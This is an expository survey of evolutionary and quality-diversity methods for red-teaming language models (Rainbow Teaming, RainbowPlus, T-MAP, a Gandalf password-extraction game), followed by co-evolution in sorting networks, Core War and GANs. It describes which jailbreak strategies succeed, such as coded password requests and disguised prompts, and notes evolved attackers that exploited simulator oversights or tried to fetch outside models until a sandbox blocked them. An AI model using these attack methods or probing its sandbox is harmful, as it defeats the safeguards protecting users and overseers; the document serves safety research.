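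Such numbers depend heavily on the choice of judge. On a sample of 100 answers, GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. But when the team aimed 1,000 prompts at 100 specific harmful behaviours from a benchmark, Llama Guard classified at least one attack as successful for 41 behaviours, while the benchmark's own classifier did so for only 7. An archive full of unsafe answers may therefore contain few that fully carry out a particular harmful request.

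Samvelyan and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Success fell when the search wrote new prompts from scratch and when it mutated prompts only within their own cells, which supports the case for goal switching. Removing the similarity filter raised success from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the average overlap in wording among the archive's prompts from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The grid was just as full, but the search had reused the same effective wording across many cells.

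In another variant, Llama Guard's score replaced the judge's comparisons. The resulting prompts did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, so the search had partly exploited its scorer.

The team then tested each finished archive on other models. The table shows the percentage of prompts that drew at least one answer in four attempts that Llama Guard classified as unsafe.

| Archive evolved against | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
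|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95 | 57 | 64 | 67 | 48 |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 10 | 96 | 65 | 12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 16 | 93 | 93 | 41 |

Attacks evolved against the Llama models often worked on other models, but attacks evolved against Mistral almost never worked on Llama 2. This is probably because simple attacks already succeed against a weakly protected model, so its archive fills up with them. A developer who wants attacks that transfer should probably evolve them against the safest model available.

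### Why retraining gave both 0.3% and 39%

Samvelyan and colleagues next used the attacks as training data. They evolved 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave 1,500 prompts, and set three aside for testing. They used a larger Llama model to write safe refusals to the other 1,200 prompts, then trained the 7B model on those refusals. The attack success rate on the 300 held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt. When they reran the whole search against the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

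The held-out prompts came from separate runs, but the search had selected all of them for their success against the old model. The same mutator had written them for the same 100 cells as the training prompts, so the retrained model had probably seen prompts similar to most of them. They also could not adapt to the retrained model. The second search tested every candidate against the retrained model and could build on whatever still worked. The 0.3% is a result from the second of the five levels of test, fresh attacks from the same attacker, and the 39% is from the third, the same search run again.

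Repetition also widens the gap. A cell counts as a success if the search finds one working prompt among all those it tries there. The search tested at least 16 prompts per iteration and the filter removed about a quarter of them, which leaves roughly 240 tries per cell. If each try independently had a 0.3% chance of working, the share of cells with at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.997^{240} \approx 0.51$$

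This estimate is crude, because some cells are harder than others and the candidates descend from one another. But it shows that an attacker with a success rate of 0.3% per prompt can still eventually break a large share of the cells.

The 39% is therefore the better guide to what a persistent attacker could do with this method. It is still far below 92%, and the team expected more rounds of search and training to lower it, but did not run them. The training also seemed to give some protection against PAIR, a different method in which a language model keeps revising its prompt after failures. PAIR's success rate fell from 14% to 0%, though it was already low. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one percentage point. Neither test measures over-refusal, which is a concern after training only on refusals.

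*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that developers also used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models. In all these searches, the attacks evolve against a fixed target, whereas some simulated arms races keep an archive for each side.

### More prompts per cell

A Rainbow Teaming archive holds only 100 prompts, however long the search runs. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell keep every prompt that scores above a threshold. The score is the probability, as estimated by a small safety classifier, that the answer is unsafe, so the search no longer needs to compare prompts in pairs. A run against Ministral-8B produced about 10,400 distinct prompts. Using only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, Dang and colleagues reported a 96% success rate on one set of starting prompts, compared with 54% for their version of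 Rainbow Teaming.

Part of that gap may come from the scoring. RainbowPlus selected prompts with one Llama Guard model and measured success with a larger model from the same family. A similar arrangement inflated Llama Guard's figures in the earlier experiment. It is also unclear whether RainbowPlus's 10,400 prompts contain many more kinds of attack than Rainbow Teaming's 100, or mostly rewordings of the same ones. RainbowPlus matched Rainbow Teaming's diversity score, but Dang and colleagues calculated that score from one prompt per cell because comparing all the prompts would have taken too long.

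### Evolving strategies instead of wording

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, evolved short descriptions of attacks. Each description names a strategy (such as role play or hypothetical framing), an optional second strategy, a way of encoding the text and a persona. Templates turn the description into a prompt. The descriptions let a developer see which combinations work on which model. GPT-4o-mini was most vulnerable to hypothetical or multi-turn framing combined with encoded text, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was most vulnerable to encoded direct requests. No attack got more than an ambiguous response from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

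These profiles are tentative. The judge only looked for typical refusal phrases, and by Mitra's estimate it misclassified about 12% of responses. The prompts contained a vague placeholder where a real attack would have a specific harmful request. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) improves on both points by using a language model as the judge and drawing on 400 specific harmful behaviours.

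It is also unclear whether Mitra's search needed evolution. Mouret and Clune note that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when one can move directly from cell to cell, because one can then try them all. Mitra's archive had 216 cells, of which the search filled 36. The third axis was only prompt length, and the other two, strategy and encoding, made just 36 pairs. Thirty generations of 30 candidates would have been enough to try each pair 25 times.

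*RedDarwin* (2026) describes a much larger search space, in which the candidates are attack programs. A mutation can change how a program writes prompts, how it searches and what it does with the target's replies. The first programs come from known jailbreak methods, but their descendants don't have to match any strategy on a list.

### Variety along chosen axes

A grid encourages variety only along the axes its designer chose, which is the main objection to these methods. Rainbow Teaming could fill all 100 cells without trying an attack spread over several messages, because every entry in its archive is a single prompt. Samvelyan and colleagues list its fixed, predefined features as a limitation.

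Even along the chosen axes, labels can overstate how much attacks differ. *T-MAP* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to search for attacks on agents that use tools such as email and file systems. Its grid has 64 cells, one for each combination of eight risk categories and eight attack styles. On average, about 37 cells held an attack that the agent carried out in full, but those attacks produced only about 22 different sequences of tool calls. Some prompts that differed in category or style therefore led to the same actions.

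Chosen axes do help when the designer has a specific question. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked how a model's failures depend on how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority its writer claims. They divided each scale into 25 steps to form a grid. Llama-3-8B failed in 370 of the 394 cells that the search filled, GPT-OSS-20B in 146 of 227, and GPT-5-Mini in none. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled more of the grid than MAP-Elites did, although it has no mechanism for keeping attacks varied. But it found only half as many failing cells, so judging by coverage alone would have favoured the less useful search.

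One response to the objection is to replace the regular grid with a Voronoi tessellation, in which each cell contains the points closest to one of a set of centres. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) describes a version of MAP-Elites that does this. The number of cells then need not grow with the number of features, so a designer can include many more features, although someone still has to supply them.

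Novelty search has no cells. The original version ignores fitness and rewards a candidate for being far from earlier ones. A later variant, novelty search with local competition, also rewards candidates for outperforming their nearest neighbours, and its archive grows without a fixed structure. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) notes that novelty rewards also appear in reinforcement learning. But the designer of a novelty search still has to choose a measure of distance, and the search can drift away from a region and later return to it. In Mouret and Clune's experiment with small networks, MAP-Elites outperformed novelty search with local competition on all four of their measures, including coverage.

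A third response is to let a trained model decide which attacks are alike. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, grouped similar prompts into "species" without using a grid. They compared two measures of similarity. One used embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The other used a model that estimates whether one text implies another. Their density-based grouping method linked prompts through chains of close neighbours, so prompts at opposite ends of a chain could be quite different.

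When the method used embeddings on a fixed collection of 3,139 prompts, 1.7% of the grouped prompts were in a species about another topic. With the implication measure, 81% were, because chains of loosely related prompts had merged into one very large species.

The difference persisted in live searches of 2,000 prompts. Across ten runs, the median number of species was 55 with embeddings and 2 with the implication measure, yet the best prompts were equally fit. The variety of the best prompts declined during the search under both measures. With learned similarity, the designer does not have to name the axes, but the choice of model largely determines which attacks count as different.

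### Finds that no cell described

An archive's axes do not fully determine what its cells contain. The clearest example is MADRID, the method that inspired Rainbow Teaming. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues used it in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) to look for weaknesses in TiZero, a program trained for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football.

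MADRID searches over starting positions for the players and the ball. One part of the descriptor is the ball's location, in one of 160 zones of the pitch. The other is one of 51 reference players, which consist of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. The fitness of a starting position $\theta$ is an estimate of TiZero's regret, meaning how much better the reference player does there than TiZero does:

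$$\text{regret}(\theta) = V_\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V_\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

$V_\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T)$ is the result when the reference player $\pi_R$ plays TiZero, $\pi_T$, and $V_\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$ is the result when TiZero plays itself. A goal for the first-named side counts as 1, a goal against it as −1 and no goal as 0. If a weak bot scores from a position where TiZero can't, the regret is 1. Comparing the two results helps exclude positions from which nobody could do well.

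From random starting positions, the reference players did slightly worse than TiZero. From the positions that MADRID found, they scored against it about 70% of the time. A version of MADRID that kept the archive but generated every new position from scratch fell behind as the search went on, so mutating stored positions helped here too.

The researchers then watched the worst cases. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. It also struggled to stop opponents who moved slowly with the ball, because its defenders always sprinted and tried to block instead of tackling. The descriptor did not include offside, own goals or running speed, so the researchers had not anticipated these mistakes. However, some of the starting positions may never occur in a real match. The archive also did not label the mistakes, so people had to recognise them on video.

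Most of the language-model results are of the planned kind. When Rainbow Teaming fills the cell for fraud and role play, the wording may be new, but the risk and the style were already on a list. The same is true of RainbowPlus and Mitra's combinations, which reveal which of the listed weaknesses a particular model has. T-MAP is only partly planned, because it fixes the risks and styles in advance but searches for sequences of tool calls that would cause the harm.

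## Simulated arms races, from sorting networks to Core War

Rainbow Teaming and similar methods search for attacks on a fixed target, whereas in a simulation both sides can evolve. Experimenters can also save every competitor and run matches between any of them, even one from the start of a run and one from the end, which helps them tell whether the competitors are improving or merely changing.

### Sorting networks and their parasites

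A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Shorter lists make faster programs and circuits. In 1962, Bose and Nelson published a method that needed 65 comparisons to sort 16 numbers and conjectured that this was the minimum. Others soon found networks with 63 and then 62, and in 1969 Green found one with 60.

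Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to evolve such a network. He placed a population of 65,536 candidates on a grid, where each bred with near neighbours. All started with the same 32 comparisons, taken from the best human designs. A candidate's fitness was the share of a random sample of inputs that it sorted correctly, and the better half of the population produced the next generation. After runs of up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons.

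Hillis identified two causes. The population had settled on a few decent designs that could not improve without first getting worse. The tests had also become too easy: nearly every surviving network passed most of them, so the scores barely distinguished good networks from slightly flawed ones.

Random tests can miss a flaw in a sorting network. A network for three numbers sorts any input by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Without the last comparison, it still sorts seven of the eight possible inputs made of zeros and ones, and fails only on 1, 1, 0. A random input of zeros and ones therefore exposes the flaw one time in eight, while a test that uses 1, 1, 0 always exposes it.

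Hillis therefore let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 inputs that scored a point for every input the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. If a flawed design spread, the inputs that exposed its flaw spread after it, and the design lost its advantage. Runs with a fixed measure of fitness tended to stall after a few hundred generations, but those with parasites were still changing after tens of thousands. The best network from the runs with parasites had 61 comparisons, one more than Green's.

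The gain may not come entirely from co-evolution. Parasites also reduced the testing needed in each generation, so the runs could go on for longer. Hillis tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but he published details only of the evolving version, so his results don't show how much of the benefit came from tests responding to the networks rather than merely changing. Parasites can also win so often that the two sides disengage. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) returned to sorting networks with less virulent parasites, and its results suggested that reducing virulence can help.

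A 16-input sorting network that sorts all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ sequences of zeros and ones will sort any 16 values. Passing these tests therefore proves that the network works and has not merely overfitted to its parasites. No comparable set of tests exists for a spam filter or a language model.

### Playing champions against their ancestors

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, each controlled by a small neural network. They needed to measure progress without a complete list of tests, and they could not rely on scores from current matches.

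To solve this, they waited until the end of a run, then played the best pursuer from each generation against the best evader from the same generation and from every earlier one. They plotted the scores as a grid of shaded squares, called a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponents". If a side is making steady progress, its champions beat old opponents by wider margins than recent ones, and the shading changes smoothly. If the two sides are cycling, a champion beats recent opponents but loses to some older ones, which produces diagonal bands. In the three-by-three game, for example, D1 returns after the attacker has played A2, A3 and A1. D1 limits A1, the latest attack, to a success rate of 0.1, but A2, the oldest, succeeds at a rate of 0.9.

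Real plots are harder to read. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, tested the method on rock-paper-scissors, where they could check independently what the players were doing. Each player was a set of three probabilities, and two populations of 20 evolved for 256 generations. The populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the plot showed clear bands once the researchers had blurred out small details. But irregular cycles and random drift both produced a patchwork of rectangles that resembled tartan. Of 22 plots they found in the literature, ten were tartan, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and none had regular bands. Some researchers had treated tartan as evidence of cycling, which it can't establish by itself.

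Even a clear CIAO plot measures only one kind of progress. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current competitors (local), earlier ones (historical) and new ones (global). They judged that competitive co-evolution had not yet shown long-term global progress, and that its most common outcome was a cycle in which populations kept abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. Matches against ancestors can reveal historical progress, but those ancestors all come from the same run and may share the same weaknesses, so measuring global progress requires opponents from outside the run.

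### A growing line of Core War programs

Core War, a game from 1984, has a large supply of such opponents because hobbyists have been writing programs for it ever since. Each program is both an attacker and a defender, and they all share a simulated memory, usually a ring of 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. The simulator runs one instruction from each program in turn. Any program can overwrite any cell, and a program that runs a DAT instruction loses the process that ran it. Some programs scatter DAT instructions through memory, some make many copies of themselves, and some search for the enemy before attacking.

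Kumar and colleagues used the game for *Digital Red Queen*. Their method starts from a single program, $w_0$. In each round $t$, it evolves a new program to do as well as possible in a battle with all the earlier champions at once:

$$w_t = \arg\max_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Fitness}(w;\, \{w_0, \dots, w_{t-1}\})\big]$$

The expectation is an average over random starting positions. The earlier champions never change. A battle between $N$ programs lasts $T$ steps, and at every step the surviving programs share $N/T$ points equally:

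$$\text{Fitness}(w_i) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T} \cdot \frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau}$$

$A^i_\tau$ is 1 if program $i$ is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. If two programs fight and one stops running halfway through, the survivor earns 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. A program therefore gains by surviving and by eliminating others early.

Within each round, MAP-Elites searches for programs and stores them in a grid, sorted by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, mutates the programs. It is given a short manual for the programming language, the code of one stored program, and a request to change the code in ways that might improve it. It is not given any battle results, so all the feedback comes from selection. Larger models did not do significantly better in preliminary tests.

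The team first ran single rounds, evolving a specialist against each of 294 fixed opponents written by people. A single program that the language model wrote without search beat 1.7% of these opponents on average. Keeping the best of eight such attempts against each opponent gave a set of programs that together beat 22.1%. The evolved specialists together beat 89.1% and beat or tied 96.3%, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%.

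The 96.3% counts a human program as matched if any specialist beats or ties it, and one of the specialists had evolved specifically to beat that program. A player could achieve this result only by knowing the opponent in advance and sending the right specialist. A player choosing blindly would do about as well as the average specialist. Search against a fixed opponent had produced specialists that together matched almost all the human programs, though each was severely overfitted.

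Runs with many rounds did better. The team started 96 of them, each from a different human-written program, and measured the champions' generality, which is the share of 317 human-written programs that a champion beats or ties one-on-one. Average generality rose over the rounds. One champion beat 80.1% of the human-written programs and beat or tied 84.5%. This is global progress by Simione and Nolfi's definition, because none of these opponents took part in the later rounds. The test corresponds roughly to the fourth of the five levels, because the opponents come from a different source but their human authors had no chance to study the new champions and respond.

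Kumar and colleagues also varied how many previous champions each new program had to face. Generality rose at every setting, even when the only opponent was the champion from the round before. That version still had some memory, because every round's search could start from the code of all earlier champions. A longer history reduced cycles, as a hall of fame should. The team found 77% fewer intransitive trios of programs when each program faced up to ten predecessors instead of one, though some cycles remained.

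As the rounds went on, programs from the 96 different runs also came to behave more alike, as measured by each program's list of scores against the human programs. Their code, compared using embeddings of the source text, stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, such as the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. They stress that the effect is weak. It appears only in statistics over many runs, and their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

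Some of that convergence follows from the rise in generality. If two programs each beat 80% of the opponents, at least 60% of the opponents must lose to both, whereas two programs that each beat 28% may have no defeated opponents in common. Similar scores therefore don't prove that the programs fight in similar ways.

To test what MAP-Elites contributed, the team replaced the grid with a single cell, so that every new program competed with the best program so far. This search found weaker programs than the full grid did in each round, and the gap was larger in later rounds. In the filled grids, programs that started many processes did best, probably because an opponent has to stop all of them. Among programs with few processes, those that spread widely through memory did better.

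### Archives on both sides

*Digital Red Queen* uses a varied archive within each round, but it carries forward just one new champion. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, describe a method, GAME for short, that looks for many different strategies on both sides. It works in generations:

1. Take a set of opponents from one side and keep them fixed.
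2. Run MAP-Elites for the other side, with a separate archive for each opponent.
3. Choose a few dozen varied elites from all the archives.
4. Play these against the previous opponents, store the results as a starting point for the next search, and switch sides.

GAME doesn't require the designer to choose the axes of the archives. It records a video of each match, and an image model called CLIP turns the frames into an embedding, so matches that look alike lie close together. Each archive has a fixed number of cells, so when a match looks new enough to become the centre of a new cell, GAME removes one of the two old centres that lie closest together.

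Anne and colleagues tested GAME on a battle game, a wrestling match between soft robots, and a card game in which each side builds a deck. In the wrestling and card games, they compared it with a search that evolved only one side. GAME found better strategies but covered fewer of the possible behaviours.

Such comparisons are difficult, as Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*. Fitness in an ordinary archive depends only on the solution, but in a contest it also depends on the opponent. A cat that catches a mouse that barely moves scores higher than one that narrowly catches the best mouse ever evolved, so picking the highest-scoring cat in an archive may amount to picking the one that faced the weakest mouse. Coverage has a similar flaw. If a cat always runs straight at its prey, fifty mice that flee in different directions will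 produce fifty different videos, and the archive will seem to contain a wide range of cats.

The original version of GAME has both problems when it chooses the next opponents, because it compares elites that earned their scores against different rivals. The 2026 version first has every elite play every member of the previous set. It ranks those opponents from easiest to hardest for each elite, then groups elites with similar rankings and keeps the one with the best average in each group. Two attackers therefore count as different if they do well against different defenders, regardless of how they look on video.

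Anne and colleagues also propose six measures, all calculated from a separate tournament between the final strategies of every version. Two of them are close relatives of the formulas from game theory. If $f_{rb}$ is the score of strategy $r$ against opponent $b$, then

$$\text{Robustness} = \max_r \min_b f_{rb}, \qquad \text{Expertise} = \min_b \max_r f_{rb}$$

Robustness is the score of the safest single strategy against its hardest opponent. Expertise is the score against the hardest opponent when the player can see which opponent is coming and pick the best reply from the set. For the three defences in the earlier game, scored by how often they stop an attack, robustness is 0.1 and expertise is 0.9. The difference is how much the player gains by recognising the opponent in time. The specialists in Core War were similarly strong as a set of replies but poor as individual programs.

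The table gives the median results over 20 runs for the cats in a game of cat and mouse, where the cat is faster but can't turn sharply. A score above 0.5 means the cat catches the mouse.

| Measure | What it asks | Original selection | Tournament ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | How many opponents does the best strategy beat? | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Elo rank | How does the best strategy rank when beating strong opponents counts for more? | 94.1% | 99.3% |
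| Robustness | How bad is the worst result of the safest strategy? | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Coverage | How many kinds of challenge does the set contain? | 48% | 58% |
| Expertise | Does the set hold a good reply to every opponent? | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Adversarial quality-diversity | How few opponents are needed to beat every strategy at least once? | 1 | 2 |

With the original selection, at least one mouse typically escaped every cat in the set, whereas the set chosen by the tournament ranking included, for each mouse, a cat that could catch it quickly. All versions had the same total budget of 1.5 million matches, although the tournament used a third of it. The tournament ranking also raised win rates in Pong and in a game with two pursuers and two evaders. The original selection did no better overall than choosing opponents at random, so how varied the opponents looked on video seems to have been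 a poor indicator of how differently they played.

Coverage again proved unreliable. In Pong and in the four-player game, the original and random selections often had the highest coverage, yet they were no better at producing replies to difficult opponents. The last row of the table shows that, in every game, a median of three or fewer opponents was enough to beat all 50 strategies in a set, even though the strategies were chosen to differ from one another. Anne and colleagues conclude that these games don't allow many winning strategies when played by very small neural networks.

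### A red-teaming game in code

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had a language model write each side's strategy from the start, as a Python program. The model is given a current strategy, an opponent, their score and a few similar programs from the archive, and proposes a new strategy. In the quality-diversity version, the search finds the most similar stored programs by their embeddings and asks the model whether the new program is really different. A novel program joins the archive, and any other must beat its nearest neighbour to replace it. The method needs no predefined axes, but its results depend on the embeddings and on the language model's judgement of what is different, a problem Shelar and Desell also had with prompts.

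Dharna and colleagues first tried a version of the cat-and-mouse game. The programs drew on many fields of computer science, including tree search, genetic algorithms and methods for predicting an opponent's path. The best pursuers matched or beat human-designed programs. But a control version, which rewrote programs without access to any results, also produced strong pursuers. The team suspects that the language model's training data already included good solutions from textbooks and public code.

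Their second game, Gandalf, has less of this problem. A language model holds a secret password, and the attacker tries to extract it. Each attack is a prompt plus code that recovers the password from the model's reply. The seven defences are adapted from an online puzzle by the company Lakera. The table shows the median success rate, over four runs, of the attackers that each search found.

| Defence | Quality-diversity search | Control without feedback |
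|---|---|---|
| 1. None | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Instruction to keep the password secret | 100% | 100% |
| 3. Word filter on the reply | 70% | 15% |
| 4. Language model checks the reply | 70% | 15% |
| 5. Word filter on the request | 100% | 0% |
| 6. Language model checks the request | 90% | 0% |
| 7. Defences 3 to 6 together | 0% | 0% |

Feedback mattered here. Attacks on the reply filters asked for the password in some coded form, and attacks on the request filters disguised the request. The two tricks conflict because a request for a coded password is easy to recognise. No search found an attack that did both, so none broke the combined defence.

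The team then evolved defenders. To rule out blanket refusal, they required each new defender to answer a set of harmless questions correctly. Each defender faced 18 attackers from the earlier runs, three for each defence they had beaten. Within ten attempts, every version of the method, including the control, produced defenders that stopped all 18. Dharna and colleagues take this as a sign that defence is easier than attack in this game, and suggest that automated self-play would probably close weaknesses as soon as it found them.

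That is more than the experiment can support. The 18 attackers stayed fixed, so this is a test with replayed attacks, the lowest of the five levels. The defenders could also succeed easily, because their search started with defences 3 to 6 in the archive, and those four combined had already withstood every attacker. A fairer comparison would rerun the attack search on the new defenders with the same budget as before.

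### From simulated networks to real attackers

Una-May O'Reilly, Erik Hemberg and colleagues at MIT have applied co-evolution to simulated computer networks. In their RIVALS project, attackers evolve plans for disabling servers, while defenders choose how to route messages so that the network can still function. Each side's score falls as it uses more resources, much as the spammer's score in the model by Dalvi and colleagues falls with each change to a message. They later evolved attacks meant to delay a network's users, along with ways to divide the network into segments so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the rest. Operators can't try out thousands of attacks on a live network, so simulation may be the only practical way to compare such plans before an attack happens.

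But a simulated attacker can use only the moves its programmers provided. If the simulator includes server failures but not stolen passwords, the defenders will evolve under no pressure to resist password theft. The simulator acts as the threat model, and a defence's success in it is no evidence that the defence would stop attacks the simulator leaves out.

Some evolved programs have broken the intended rules anyway. Kumar and colleagues had to modify their Core War simulator because programs written by the language model exploited oversights in it, for example by generating enormous numbers. In Gandalf, some attackers tried to download another machine-learning model to help work out the password, but the isolated environment blocked them. The experimenters had good reasons to block both routes, but a criminal who found an equivalent route into a real system would use it.

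Simulated attackers also have advantages that real ones lack. They can make a million attempts, see the exact score of each, and never risk losing an account or going to prison. A success rate or number of rounds from a simulation is therefore weak evidence of how fast a real contest would move, and could lead to an overestimate or an underestimate.

Comparisons between methods are more likely to carry over, because an experimenter can change one component and repeat the entire history. Kumar and colleagues could attribute the fall in cycles to a longer memory because they ran the same 96 contests with different memory lengths. Nobody can rerun ten years of spam with a different filter. Their contest is still simple, since new programs enter one at a time and face opponents that no longer change. They point out that in real computer security, large numbers of attackers and defenders adapt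 in parallel, and suggest simulating that next.

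## Generative adversarial networks trained as populations

Since 2018, some researchers have trained image generators by letting populations of attackers and defenders adapt in parallel. They built on the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014.

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ looks at an image and estimates the probability that it is real. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe a contest over a single score $V$, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

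$$V = \underset{\text{real images } x}{\text{average}} \log D(x) \;+\; \underset{\text{random inputs } z}{\text{average}} \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)$$

The first term rewards the discriminator for rating real images near 1, and the second for rating generated images near 0. The generator affects only the second term. The best possible discriminator rates an image $x$ at $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ measure how common the image is among real and generated images. If the generator produces an image three times as often as it occurs in the real data, the best rating is 1/4. If the generator matches the real data exactly, the best rating is 1/2 for every image, and the discriminator can only guess.

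The generator plays the attacker here, but developers usually keep it and discard the discriminator. In adversarial training, the defender is the product.

### How a single pair fails

The GAN version of disengagement is the vanishing gradient. Early in training, the discriminator often recognises every fake. Its rating $D$ usually comes from a raw score, which a sigmoid function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. With the loss above, the slope that the generator can follow is proportional to $D$, so a generator whose images are rated 0.01 receives a fiftieth of the signal it would receive at 0.5.

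In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few kinds of output. Suppose a generator of handwritten digits produces convincing 1s and almost nothing else. The discriminator learns to rate 1s as likely fakes, so the generator switches to 7s, and then to something else once the discriminator learns to detect those too. The two networks can cycle this way, like the players in the three-by-three game.

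*Towards Distributed Coevolutionary GANs* (Al-Dujaili, Schmiedlechner and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that co-evolution researchers had studied such failures for decades. The paper used a toy problem in which the real data are numbers drawn from two bell curves. The generator has to find the two centres, and the discriminator marks two intervals as real. If both of the generator's guesses start at the same point, gradient training moves them identically and can't separate them. Random mutation can separate them, and a search with populations of ten often found the right centres from such a start.

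### E-GAN's three losses

Wang and colleagues' method, E-GAN, makes three copies of a generator and trains each with a different loss. The table gives the size of each loss's slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score, assuming a sigmoid output.

| Generator's loss | Formula | Slope at $D = 0.01$ | Slope at $D = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | $\tfrac12 \log(1 - D)$ | 0.005 | 0.25 |
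| Heuristic | $-\tfrac12 \log D$ | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| Least squares | $(D - 1)^2$ | 0.020 | 0.25 |

The heuristic and minimax losses give equally strong signals when the discriminator is undecided, but the heuristic loss gives a signal about 100 times as strong when the discriminator is confident. However, it can make training unstable later. Wang and colleagues also expected the least-squares loss to avoid vanishing gradients, but it does so only partly with a sigmoid.

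After each update, E-GAN keeps the copy with the highest fitness:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))] - \gamma \log \lVert \nabla_D L_D \rVert$$

The first term is the discriminator's average rating of the copy's images. $L_D$ is the discriminator's loss, and the second term penalises a generator that would cause a large correction to the discriminator. Wang and colleagues treat a large correction as a sign of collapse, because the discriminator can easily learn to reject an image that the generator keeps repeating. $\gamma$ sets the balance between quality and variety.

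On artificial data with 8 or 25 clusters of points, training with any single loss caused some collapse, while E-GAN matched the clusters closely. On CIFAR-10, E-GAN reached a higher Inception score than GANs trained with a single loss. This score is high when an image classifier labels the generated images confidently and the labels vary. The search selected the minimax loss more often later in training, when the generator's images were harder to recognise as fake and that loss gave a useful signal.

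Training E-GAN on 64 by 64 pixel images took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Its population is very small, since one generator survives each step and faces one discriminator. A later method, *CDE-GAN* (2020), evolves several discriminators as well.

### Lipizzaner's grid of neighbours

Al-Dujaili and colleagues' system, Lipizzaner, keeps populations on both sides. It places one generator and one discriminator in each cell of a square grid whose opposite edges join up. Each cell repeats four steps:

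1. Copy the pairs from the four adjacent cells, which gives five generators and five discriminators.
2. Test every generator against every discriminator and select strong performers.
3. Train the selected networks by gradient descent, and make small random changes to their learning rates, which control the size of each update.
4. Keep the best generator and discriminator.

A learning rate survives if the network it helped to train does well. Good networks spread from neighbour to neighbour, so distant parts of the grid can stay different for a while. At the end, Lipizzaner returns the five generators of one neighbourhood and evolved probabilities for choosing among them. Like the random mixture of defences in the three-by-three game, this mixture lets several specialised generators cover what none of them covers alone.

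In the first experiments, an ordinary GAN trained on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity portraits, collapsed and had not recovered ten generations later. A four-cell Lipizzaner grid recovered from a collapse within one generation and avoided collapse in most runs. Al-Dujaili and colleagues showed these results only as sample images.

Schmiedlechner, Ng and colleagues (2018), in *Lipizzaner*, added measurements with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network trained to recognise photographs turns every image into a list of features, and the FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of those features for real images ($x$) and generated ones ($g$):

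$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_x - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_x + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_x \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Lower is better. Both poor images and missing kinds of image raise the distance.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, larger grids had lower FIDs. A larger grid also trains more networks, so it has more chances to produce a good result by luck. To account for this, the team trained a single pair 2,880 times, which took about as much computing as their experiments with a 144-cell grid. The best of those runs had an FID of 22.5, while the worst result from a 64-cell grid was 21.5. This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that interaction between the pairs helps. The comparison still favored the grid somewhat, because its output mixed five generators in proportions tuned for a good score.

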